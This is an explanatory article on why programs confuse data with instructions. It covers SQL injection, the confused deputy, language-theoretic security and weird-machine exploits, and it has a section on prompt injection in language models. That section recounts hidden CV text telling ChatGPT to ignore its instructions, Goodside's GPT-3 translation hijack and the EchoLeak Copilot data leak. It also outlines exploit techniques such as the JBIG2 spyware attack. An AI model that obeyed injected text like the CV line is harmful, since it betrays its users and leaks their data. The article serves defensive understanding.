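# Separating untrusted data from instructions in powerful interpreters, and prompt injection

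## How programs tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is a security flaw in software built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when the model treats text as an instruction although the developer meant it as data, such as an email to be summarised. Flaws of this kind are much older than language models. Any program that takes input from strangers has to keep that input separate from its owner's instructions, and attackers have found ways to defeat that separation for decades.

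Untrusted data is input that someone other than the system's owner or user can write, such as a comment on a web page, an incoming email or an uploaded file. An interpreter, in the broad sense that matters for security, is any program whose input steers its behaviour. A clear example is SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers, which compiles each command into a small byte-code program and runs it. A file parser, which turns the bytes of a photograph or document into something on a screen, is a less obvious example, but those bytes also determine which parts of its code run next. Language models are an extreme case, since a paragraph of ordinary English can switch one from translating to writing software.

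### The universal machine

Early calculating machines had their instructions built into the gears or wiring, and the only data were the numbers the operator supplied. The idea of treating instructions as data came from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of current state and symbol read, and specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Doubling a row of strokes takes one table and adding two numbers takes another, so each task needs its own machine.

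Turing then showed that a single machine could do the work of all the others. *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?* (Johnson, 2021) describes this universal machine as starting with a description of another machine on its tape, next to that machine's input. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, carries it out on the simulated tape, and repeats. The program is now a string of symbols on the same tape as the data, rather than part of the mechanism. Only its position and the rules for reading the tape make it a program.

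Practical computers also keep programs and data in one storage medium, following the stored-program design associated with John von Neumann. This lets people download a program like any other file, and lets one program write another. Some writers blame the design for attacks in which carefully made data runs as code. Johnson found such a weakness even in Marvin Minsky's textbook universal machine of 1967.

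Processor makers have since restored part of the separation between instructions and data. The operating system divides memory into pages and sets permissions on each one, including whether the processor may run instructions from it. Pages that hold input or working values are normally marked no-execute. If a program jumps into such a page, the processor raises a fault and the operating system usually shuts the program down. This protection applies only to machine code. A database engine can still act on a command stored in a no-execute page, because the processor treats the command as data and runs only the engine's code, which is in an executable page. Each interpreter therefore needs its own boundary between instructions and data.

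### What no algorithm can decide

A machine or programming language is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Nearly all general-purpose languages are Turing-complete. As a result, some yes-or-no questions about their programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every input.

The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. As Spring (2023) recounts in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, if such an algorithm existed, a programmer could extend it into a program that would both halt and not halt when given its own description.

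Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to program behaviour in general. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, such as "never outputs the password", then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Both theorems are about all programs at once, so a tool may still settle the question for one program or for every program in a deliberately limited language. Spring points to many specialised tools that do well on specific properties in specific kinds of system. An interpreter's designer can therefore either restrict what the input can express or accept that no general method will predict what every input will make the program do.

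### A name typed into a web form

SQL, the language in which programmers write commands for most databases, offers the standard example of the boundary failing and of a complete repair. Suppose a web page has a box for a customer's name and returns that customer's balance, as in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that works on web security. The careless way to build the page is to paste the contents of the box into the middle of a command:

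`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '[the visitor's text]'`

This works for a visitor called Smith. The engine receives a single string, splits it into words and punctuation, and treats the text between the two quotation marks as the name to look for. But a visitor called O'Brien gets an error message, because the apostrophe in his name is the same character as the closing quotation mark. The engine ends the name after the O and tries to parse "Brien" as part of the command.

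An attacker can deliberately end the value early, as O'Brien did by accident, by typing a quotation mark and then adding SQL that makes the whole string grammatical again. If the added SQL is a condition that is true of every row, the page can return every customer's balance. This attack, called SQL injection, works because pasting destroys provenance, the record of where a piece of input came from. Once the two texts are one string, the engine cannot distinguish the programmer's characters from the visitor's.

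One response is to clean the input, either by rejecting suspicious words or by escaping, which means putting a special mark in front of each quotation mark so that the engine takes it as an ordinary character. OWASP strongly discourages reliance on escaping and will not vouch for it in all situations. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency and the federal police, calls cleaning brittle and easy to get around. Both recommend the parameterised query, a database command whose structure the programmer fixes before the user's values go in:

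`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The application first sends only this text, in which a question mark stands for the missing value. The engine parses it and determines that the command will search one table, compare one column with one value and return the matching balance. The documentation of PostgreSQL, another widely used database, calls the result a prepared statement and lists filling in the values as a separate, later step. The visitor's text is then supplied as the missing value. Because parsing is already over, the engine treats a quotation mark, and any SQL after it, as characters to compare with those stored in the table. It looks for a customer whose name is the entire string and presumably finds none.

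This procedure does not need to recognise hostile input, and an attacker gains nothing by knowing exactly how it works. People judge proposed defences against prompt injection by that standard.

A slot in a prepared statement can hold a value but not the name of a table or column. Where those names must vary, OWASP advises programmers to choose them from a fixed list. Programmers also have to use prepared statements for them to help. MySQL has offered them since 2004, yet CISA and the FBI wrote their alert because attackers had just exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that better defaults have made SQL injection rare on websites. Both accounts agree that prepared statements work where programmers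 use them, though they disagree about how common the flaw still is.

### The confused deputy

A parameterised query prevents a visitor's input from changing the command, but it doesn't check whether the visitor is allowed to see the balance requested. Someone who types a neighbour's name will get the neighbour's balance unless the program checks permission separately. Norm Hardy, an operating systems engineer, named this kind of failure "the confused deputy" after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

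Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, where the staff had given it special permission to write. The billing records were in the same directory. Hardy writes in *The Confused Deputy* that a customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

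Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. He called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that ends up using its privileges for someone who lacks them. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries permission to write to it. A customer who had to supply a capability instead of typing a file name could pass on only the access he already had.

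At Tymshare, the file name was treated as data throughout, and the damage came from the privileges the program used when it acted on that name. A system can therefore keep commands and data perfectly separate and still do what an outsider wants.

### One sequence of tokens

A parameterised query relies on parsing being finished before the data arrives, but a language model has no equivalent stage. An application built on a language model typically combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task requires into a single text, called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

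Everything in the sequence can influence the model's calculation of the next token. David C writes that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside a language model, only the next token. Chat systems insert special tokens to mark where the developer's part ends and the user's begins, but these are tokens in the same sequence, and their influence depends on the model's training. By contrast, a database engine is built to treat whatever fills the question mark in a prepared statement as data.

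An employer's system might, for example, instruct a model to score how well each CV meets a job's requirements, and then append the CVs. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes Louis Taylor, a British recruiter who changed all the type in an engineer's CV to black and found a line the applicant had set in white. The line told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and describe the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. A human reader would have seen only a blank margin, but a model given the file's text receives the hidden line along with the rest.

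*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) called this indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who has no access to the model, leaves text where somebody else's system will pick it up, in a web page, an email, a file or a software tool's result, and harms the person using that system. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and enters the text himself, as an applicant would by typing the same line into a chat with an employer's screening bot. Most discussion before that paper had assumed the direct form.

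It is unclear how many CVs carry such lines. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, told the newspaper that about 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, but that may include invisible keywords, an older trick, so the two figures probably do not measure the same thing. There is even less evidence that the trick works. Taylor's applicant did not get the job. One graduate got a single interview from about 60 applications, then six from the next 30 or so after adding hidden prompts, but luck or a better month for hiring could explain the difference.

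### Discovery and naming in 2022

At least two people discovered prompt injection independently. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the security company first emailed OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, privately about it on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI acknowledged the email within half an hour. Preamble published nothing about the report until 22 September, after Riley Goodside had shown the same weakness on Twitter. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same order of events and credits the May report to Jon Cefalu.

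Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction. It did so again after he warned it that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and told it to keep translating regardless.

A day later, on 12 September, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He chose the name for its likeness to SQL injection, because developers were building prompts by joining strings together, just as careless programmers build database commands. Within the week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

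Willison first wanted to fix prompt injection by sending the model two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data, as a parameterised query does. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that text in the input could still take over the model. Separating the inputs in the application's call does not help if the model then processes both in the same way. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

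### EchoLeak

In 2022 an injection usually just made a model write something silly. Injections became more dangerous once companies connected models to private files and gave them tools. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, can draw on a user's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could make it expose this material by sending the user one email, without the user clicking on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, a model that takes actions on someone's behalf.

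Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The company says the flaw affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only of what an attacker could have done. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and classifies it as command injection, a category much older than language models.

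Copilot was also a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It had the user's permission to read internal files, and a sender without that permission could use Copilot's access just by sending an email. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents "use trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'", and that a lasting fix would require either a redesigned model or mandatory controls in the software around it.

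### The positions

Researchers disagree over whether the boundary between instructions and data can be restored, and where. One school in computer security wants programs to accept only input languages simple enough for a small piece of code to check completely. People who study software exploitation warn that bugs can let an attacker's input act as a program even when the input format was never supposed to allow it. Sceptics about language models, including the NCSC's David C, expect injections to become rarer but see no prospect of a guarantee against them while instructions and data share one sequence. Many machine-learning researchers think that better training or a different architecture can make models distinguish the two. Others would accept a fallible model and have ordinary code around it permit or refuse each action. Developers of filters try to catch hostile text before the model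 reads it, but critics doubt that any filter can stop an attacker who has studied it. Some question the aim itself, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. Researchers also disagree over whether more capable models are harder to hijack or more useful to whoever succeeds.

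## The case for keeping input languages simple

A parameterised query is safe because the programmer decides in advance what the command can be. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, extends that approach to everything a program reads. Its supporters want programmers to define exactly which inputs are valid, keep the definition simple, and reject anything that doesn't fit before acting on any of it. Meredith Patterson built an early defence of this kind against SQL injection as a doctoral student in 2005. In December 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out the general theory in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* and claimed that a system whose valid inputs are not simple to parse "cannot in practice be made secure".

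### Input as a program

A parser starts in one state, reads a character, and moves to another state that depends on that character. The order of the characters therefore determines the order of the states, much as a program's instructions determine what a processor does. Bratus, Darley and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* (2014) that "every input is in fact a program for its target".

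Some of these programs can do very little. The parser for a box that accepts only a four-digit PIN can reach only a handful of states, whatever the visitor types. A TrueType font file can do much more, because this common format includes a Turing-complete instruction language for scaling the shapes of letters. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes an attack that combined a memory bug with those instructions to alter the memory of the operating system's core.

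In *The Bugs We Have to Kill*, Bratus, Patterson and Shubina (2015) argue that any sufficiently complex format is indistinguishable from byte-code, and that the program reading it is indistinguishable from a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. They argue that this is true even of formats that weren't designed to be programmable, because bugs and surplus features can give an attacker an unintended computer to program, known as a weird machine.

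Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, compared parsers with bridges in an interview with Farrow (*Interview with Sergey Bratus*, 2020). An engineer designs a bridge for a stated wind speed, but a parser has to withstand any input. Its safety depends on whether the programmer can predict what it will do with every possible input, which is much easier for some kinds of input language than for others.

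### The ladder of languages

In this theory a language is a set of strings, and a recogniser is code that accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed a hierarchy of languages, ordered by how permissive their grammars are. Each step up requires a more powerful machine to recognise the languages at that level.

Regular languages are the simplest class in the Chomsky hierarchy, and the set of four-digit PINs is one of them. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognise PINs with six states: one for each number of digits read, from zero to four, and one for failure. It makes one move per character, so it always finishes, and a programmer can draw the whole machine and check every move.

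Context-free languages allow unlimited nesting, as in the set of correctly matched brackets, which includes `(()())` but not `(()()`. No finite-state machine can recognise this set. A machine with ten states that reads ten opening brackets passes through eleven depths of nesting, counting zero, so at least two depths share a state. The machine will treat those two depths identically from then on. If it accepts the right number of closing brackets for one depth, it will wrongly accept the same number for the other.

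Adding a stack solves the problem. The machine puts a marker on the stack for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and accepts the input if the stack is empty at the end. Computer scientists call this machine a pushdown automaton. It is deterministic if it never has more than one possible next move. JSON, a format web applications use to exchange data, has this kind of nesting.

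In a context-sensitive language, the validity of one part can depend on another part some distance away. One example is the language of strings such as `aabbcc`, which have equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. A single stack can match the b's against the a's, but doing so empties it before the c's arrive. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues put formats with length fields at this level or higher, because a number in one place determines where another part ends. An algorithm can still decide whether a string belongs to a context-sensitive language, but this can take an enormous amount of computation. According to *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019), the hardest cases are as difficult as many problems that researchers believe take exponential time.

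Recognising languages at the top level requires a Turing machine. One such language is the set of all programs that eventually stop. A recogniser can run a program and accept it once it stops, but if the program runs for ever, the recogniser never gives an answer. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) defines the level by this property, requiring a recogniser to accept every member of the language in finite time but allowing it to run for ever on any other input. A security check with that property is of little use, since an attacker can send input on which it never finishes.

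LangSec's supporters sometimes blur the difference between checking an input's grammar and predicting its effects. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman and colleagues write that validating SQL became hopeless once a clause for recursive queries made it Turing-complete. Yet their technical report classifies the grammars of PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL as deterministic context-free, so it is easy to check that a command is grammatical. Rice's theorem instead rules out a general method for predicting the command's effects.

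Their remedy for SQL injection avoids the difficulty because any one application needs only a few kinds of query. Its programmer can define that small subset of SQL and generate a parser that rejects all other queries. For example, the parser for a page that looks up one customer would reject a query for every customer's balance, even though that query is valid SQL.

### Recognise fully, then process

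One of LangSec's slogans is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", meaning that a program should check that its whole input is valid before acting on any of it. Many programs instead scatter their checks through the code that does the processing, which the field calls shotgun parsing. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of a bad input, so its state is hard to predict.

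Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014 and long since fixed, shows what can go wrong. It was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. One computer could test a connection by sending a "heartbeat" message containing some data and a number giving the data's length, and the other would send the same data back. The message travelled inside a record with its own length. The two lengths had to be consistent, but OpenSSL never compared them. If a sender supplied a few bytes and claimed to have sent thousands, OpenSSL copied thousands of bytes from its memory into the reply, which could include a password or an encryption key stored next to the message.

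In the 2015 talk *My Favorite Things*, Bratus treats the lengths in a heartbeat message as part of its grammar. On this view, a heartbeat with inconsistent lengths was invalid, and OpenSSL should have rejected it before copying anything. The attack worked because OpenSSL used a false length without checking it; the attacker's bytes never ran as code or became a command.

Momot and colleagues reviewed all 47 catalogued OpenSSL vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 and judged that LangSec's rules would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input instead of rejecting it. They attributed none to an input language above the deterministic context-free level. The survey is good evidence for checking input completely before using it, though the reviewers were themselves LangSec advocates. It gives much less support to the claim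 that complex grammars cause vulnerabilities.

### Two programs, one message

The argument for simple grammars is stronger when two programs have to agree. A website's certificate is a signed file stating which domain it belongs to. A certificate authority reads the applicant's request and signs it, and browsers later read the result. Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman found more than 20 ways that programs could interpret the same certificate data differently. An attacker could ask for a certificate that the authority read as naming an obscure domain and a browser read as naming a bank. LangSec researchers call such a disagreement a parser differential. The attack can work without either program crashing or running hostile code.

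Android phones had a similar flaw. Java code checked the signature on an app's package, and C++ code installed the app. The two handled certain numbers differently, so they could read different contents from the same package, which allowed an attacker to install content that nobody had signed. According to Bratus, the first fixes kept both parsers, and the eventual solution used one parser for both jobs.

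At the twelfth LangSec workshop (2026), Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas reported 14 new disagreements of this kind among Python's three built-in modules for reading pickle, a format often used to save machine-learning models. Four of them could let a malicious file past security scanners like those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Programmers have long followed the advice of Jon Postel, an Internet pioneer, to be liberal in what they accept. As a result, programs repair malformed input in different ways. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (2012), Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus blame misreadings of the advice for much of the Internet's insecurity. Momot and colleagues criticize the advice itself more harshly and want programmers to be "definite" about what they accept.

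LangSec recommends input languages no more complex than deterministic context-free ones, because an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars describe exactly the same language. This is impossible for context-free grammars in general. The theorem applies to grammars, however, and most parsers are hand-written programs with no written grammar. Momot and colleagues therefore recommend generating parsers from a formal grammar, though they admit that the known method for comparing grammars is hardly practical for ordinary developers.

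### What a simple language leaves out

Simple input languages limit what software can do, and people want web pages that run programs and documents that contain forms and scripts. Bratus says in *Theory of Insecurity* that designers' desire for more functionality has made some protocols effectively impossible to secure. Momot and colleagues reply that a data format almost never needs a grammar above the deterministic context-free level. Advocates of simple formats usually cite JSON. Bratus and colleagues counted about 60 catalogued flaws associated with it, compared with more than 600 for XML, a more elaborate format. The gap probably overstates the effect of grammar, because XML is also older and has had more uses in which to accumulate flaws.

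That reply doesn't help someone who wants the page to run a program. Browser makers kept JavaScript and confined it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The overhead of validating input at every function boundary also deters adoption, according to J Peter Brady and Sean Smith, who presented a way to reduce it at the 2026 workshop.

A well-formed value can also be false or harmful. The Tymshare customer who overwrote the billing records supplied a valid file name. LangSec's supporters accept this. Sassaman and colleagues say that a correct parser greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but lacks "the magical power to make the system unexploitable", and Momot and colleagues expect programs to make further checks on accepted messages. In a draft of their 2014 article, Bratus and colleagues mention "malicious argumentation", in which an adversary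 offers a well-formed but specious argument that leads its recipient to a bad decision.

Other critics think the emphasis on Turing-completeness is misplaced. Dhall, a configuration language, is not Turing-complete, so every Dhall program eventually stops. But a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* (2020) pointed out that Dhall can still compute the Ackermann function, whose values grow so fast that a one-line program could run for longer than the sun will last. Ordinary servers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Inputs of Coma*, by Chang, Jiang and colleagues, describes how a single input can exhaust a carelessly written server's processor time or memory. Conversely, an operator can keep Turing-complete code from running indefinitely by stopping it after a fixed time.

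Another commenter replied that if a program is guaranteed to stop, its other properties can be proved, though the proofs may be impractical. There is also evidence that limiting running time is not enough. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts are Turing-complete programs, charges for each operation a contract performs. In 2016 an attacker exploited recursion in a contract to take a large sum from The DAO, an investment fund. The charge limited how much computing a contract could do, but it didn't make the contract's behaviour easier to predict.

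### When the input is ordinary language

LangSec's method starts with a definition of valid input, which nobody can write for the emails an assistant has to summarise. "Send me the file" is grammatical English whether it is a request to the user or an attack on the assistant, so no grammar separates the safe sentences from the dangerous ones. A filter that looks for suspicious wording relies on a guess about meaning, which is not recognition in LangSec's sense.

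Developers can still apply the advice to formats they control. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) proposes a language for messages between AI agents that stays deterministic context-free even when the agents add new vocabulary. Where a model has to read free text, the developer can restrict its output. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can pass only whole numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a preset list to the model that acts. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) has a model convert incoming text into a fixed set of fields, which ordinary code then checks. An attacker may manipulate the converting model, but its output still has to pass the check.

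A CV screener restricted in this way might return only a score from 0 to 100. A line of hidden white text in a CV could not then pass through the screener to the employer's other software, though it could still raise the score from 40 to 95.

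## How bugs and unintended computation turn data into programs

A programmer can define exactly what an input may contain and still write a faulty program to read it. A bug can then give the input more influence than its format allows. For example, a number in an image file that should only affect the size of a picture may determine which memory the program overwrites. Pontus Johnson found a flaw of this kind in one of the simplest computers ever described.

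### Minsky's universal machine

The computer is Marvin Minsky's 1967 version of Turing's universal machine, which simulates another machine described on its tape. Johnson describes a tape with four regions. The first extends left without limit and is the simulated machine's own tape, which holds the user's input. The next two hold the simulated machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. The last holds its table of rules, which is the program. The letters X and Y separate the regions, an M marks the simulated head's position, and the rest of the tape normally contains 0s and 1s.

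In Johnson's analysis, whoever sets up the machine writes the program, but the user's input is untrusted because a stranger may supply it. If that input alone can make the machine run a different program, the machine has an arbitrary code execution vulnerability. In ordinary software, 12 of the 25 entries on a 2019 list of the most dangerous programming errors can lead to one.

While Minsky's machine searches for the next rule, it marks its place on the tape by temporarily changing 0s to As and 1s to Bs. It later finds that place by looking for the point where the letters stop. The design doesn't handle As and Bs in the user's data. Johnson's input includes them, along with extra dividing marks and a second table of rules written in the same letters. The machine carries out its first genuine rule correctly, but then treats the user's letters as its own marks, moves too far left into the input,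 and starts looking for its current state there. Its routine clean-up turns As and Bs back into 0s and 1s, which also turns the user's table into valid rules.

By the end of the second cycle, the user's program is in control. The original program, a binary counter in Johnson's example, is still on the tape, but the head never goes back to it.

Johnson suggests three repairs. The first is to check beforehand that the user's region contains only 0s and 1s, which would require only a very small recogniser. The second is to remove rules the machine doesn't need. Minsky left the most common rules out of his diagram and let readers assume they applied everywhere. This convention created about 70 unnecessary rules, and the attack uses nearly 30 of them. The third is to write the user's data in special symbols that only 17 of the machine's 184 rules can read or write, because only those 17 need to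 operate on that part of the tape.

NVD's *CVE-2021-32471*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, repeats Johnson's statement that the vulnerability "has no real-world implications". He was more interested in why such flaws are so common. This machine is very simple, so complexity, which security experts often blame, is unlikely to be the cause. Storing programs and data together is part of the explanation, since the head can move from one into the other, but attackers can also take over software without changing its program. Johnson suspects that computers have an intrinsic tendency towards such flaws. A single textbook design by someone who wasn't thinking about attackers is weak evidence for that, and the repairs suggest that a slightly different universal machine would have been safe from this attack.

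### Sane, transitory and weird states

Johnson's preferred explanation is the weird machine. Security researchers had used the term for years without an agreed definition. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) described an exploit as a program written in "weird instructions", pieces of the target's own behaviour that an attacker can trigger with the right input. On this view, a working exploit proves that the target can perform a computation its owners thought impossible.

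The security researcher Thomas Dullien turned this idea into a formal model in his 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts with the program that the developer meant to write. Every real computer has finite memory, so he represents this ideal program as a possibly enormous finite-state machine, which he calls the intended finite-state machine. The developer has only a general-purpose processor to run it on, so the actual code is an emulator that makes the processor imitate the intended machine.

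Dullien then sorts the processor's possible states into three groups:

- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs on the way from one sane state to the next, and always leads to the intended destination, whatever input arrives in the meantime.
- A weird state is any other state, and has no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

A bank's program that moves money between two accounts is in a sane state before and after the transfer. Just after it debits one account, it is in a transitory state, provided that it always goes on to credit the other. If a bug makes the program treat part of a customer's address as a balance, it is in a weird state.

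Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but hardware faults and damaged copies of the code can also produce them. Once a program is in a weird state, the processor keeps applying the program's usual operations to data they weren't designed to handle, and further input determines which operations it applies. Dullien calls this accidental computer, whose instructions are the attacker's inputs, a weird machine. To exploit a program, the attacker brings it into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird state, and then sends inputs that make it violate a security property.

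This instruction set is undocumented, so attackers have to work out what each input does. Defenders have a harder task, because they must show that no sequence of inputs does any harm. Dullien lists several bugs that much of the profession judged impossible to exploit until someone exploited them.

### Two versions of a password store

Dullien's main example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. A user who sends a new password and a secret adds a pair. A user who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the program deletes the pair. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords.

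Dullien defines the security property as a game. The attacker sends the store some messages, a defender adds a random password and secret, and the attacker sends more messages. The attacker should have no better chance of obtaining the secret than by guessing a different password with each message. Dullien then also lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, and flip one bit anywhere in memory except in the processor's seven registers, the cells it uses for its current work.

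Dullien wrote two versions of the store. One keeps the pairs side by side in an array, a fixed block of memory, and searches it from the start each time. The other, meant to be faster, keeps them in a linked list, where each entry contains a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. A second linked list tracks free space.

The attacker can defeat the linked-list version. He first adds and removes pairs until the entries are in a convenient order. After the defender has stored the secret, the attacker flips a bit in one of the addresses so that it points one cell too far along. The program then reads a false entry starting at the wrong cell, treating one of the attacker's own secrets as a password, an address as the secret, and the defender's password as the address of the next entry. When the attacker asks for this entry, the program prints the address and deletes the entry, which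 overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. He sends that number as the password and receives the defender's secret.

Dullien shows that the array version is safe by comparing this attacker with one who can't alter memory. In an array, a flipped bit can only change a password or a secret. If the attacker knows the password of the pair he changes, he could have made the same change by retrieving the pair and storing a new one, and if he doesn't know it, the change tells him nothing. Two kinds of flip lead to weird states, in which two pairs have the same password or a stored secret is zero. Later messages either keep the store in a weird state or return it to a sane one, and they never reveal anything that the other attacker couldn't obtain. Dullien calculates that the flip helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra messages would, which is very few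 compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords.

The difference arises because the linked-list version stores addresses among its data. The program reads from memory where to look next, so one wrong bit can change the meaning of everything that follows. The array version calculates its addresses from constants in the code, but it is slower because it may have to check all 5,000 places to find a password.

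Dullien's proof relies on two unproven steps about which states an attacker can reach, and he leaves readers to check them against the code. The proof also assumes that an attacker can't change the registers, where the array version keeps track of its position in the block, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who could change that position. Even so, the example shows that a program can remain secure after entering a weird state.

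In both versions, the processor runs the program's code in its proper order. Many defences try to stop attackers from redirecting a program to code it shouldn't run, but these would not have protected the linked-list store. Dullien prefers defences that detect corrupted memory and stop the program. A defence that blocks one way of programming the weird machine leaves the others available, and an attacker who finds a way around the defence can reuse it on the same target.

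### Accidental computers

Other researchers have looked for unintended computers in systems that work as designed. The catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists dozens of such systems, including PowerPoint animations and the card game Magic: The Gathering.

Reusing existing code has the longest history as a method of attack. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, which tells the processor where to continue afterwards. In the classic attack of the 1990s, an overlong input overwrote this address and sent the processor to machine code in the input itself. No-execute memory prevents that. But Bratus and colleagues recount that in 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer sent the processor to code already in the program's standard library. By 2000 others were chaining such pieces together, and Gerardo Richarte described a way to write almost any program like this. The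 attacker supplies only addresses and values, and the processor runs only code it has permission to run. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, calls the mature form of this technique, return-oriented programming, Turing-complete.

Processors contain a less obvious example. A memory-management unit looks up each address a program uses in a set of tables, and raises a fault if it finds no valid entry. The processor then uses other tables to determine its response. In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (2013), Bangert, Bratus and colleagues arranged these tables so that each fault led to another. The sequence of faults could branch and loop like a program, although the processor ran no ordinary instructions.

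CSS is the language that sets the colours, fonts and layout of web pages. People have used it to build Rule 110, a Turing-complete system in which a row of cells switch on or off according to their neighbours. For years, a person had to keep clicking the mouse to advance it, because CSS could not start the next step itself. According to the catalogue, this is apparently no longer necessary in Chrome as of February 2026, and the catalogue links to a working imitation of an x86 processor written in CSS. A 50-byte file in the JPEG XL image format can also run Rule 110, but the format seems to divide pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels, which severely limits what the cells can compute.

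None of these examples is dangerous merely because it can compute. Bangert and colleagues say their page-fault computer is neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. A website that can send CSS to a browser can usually also send JavaScript, which is a much more convenient way to run a program.

### A spyware attack hidden in an image

A real attack used JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s. The format compresses black-and-white scans by storing one copy of each letter shape and a list of the places where that shape appears. It can correct small differences by combining the copy with other pixels, using logical operations such as AND, OR and XOR.

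Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found an attack that it traced to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. The attack arrived through Apple's iMessage and infected the phone without the owner clicking on anything. It had been in use since at least February 2021, and Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, worked out how it operated. The message contained a PDF with a .gif file name and a JBIG2 image inside. Apple's software ignored the name, identified the format from the contents and decoded the file.

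The memory bug was in the code that added up how many shapes the image needed. The total could grow too large for the space reserved for it and wrap round to a small number, like an old car's odometer. The decoder then set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it. This damaged its record of the page's size, so it treated a huge area of the phone's memory as part of the picture. Drawing commands could then read and change data far outside the image.

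This wasn't enough to take over the phone, because the attackers didn't know where in memory to find what they needed. Phones place programs at unpredictable addresses to make such attacks harder. An attacker who can run JavaScript can calculate the addresses during the attack, but an image decoder reads its file once and has no scripting language.

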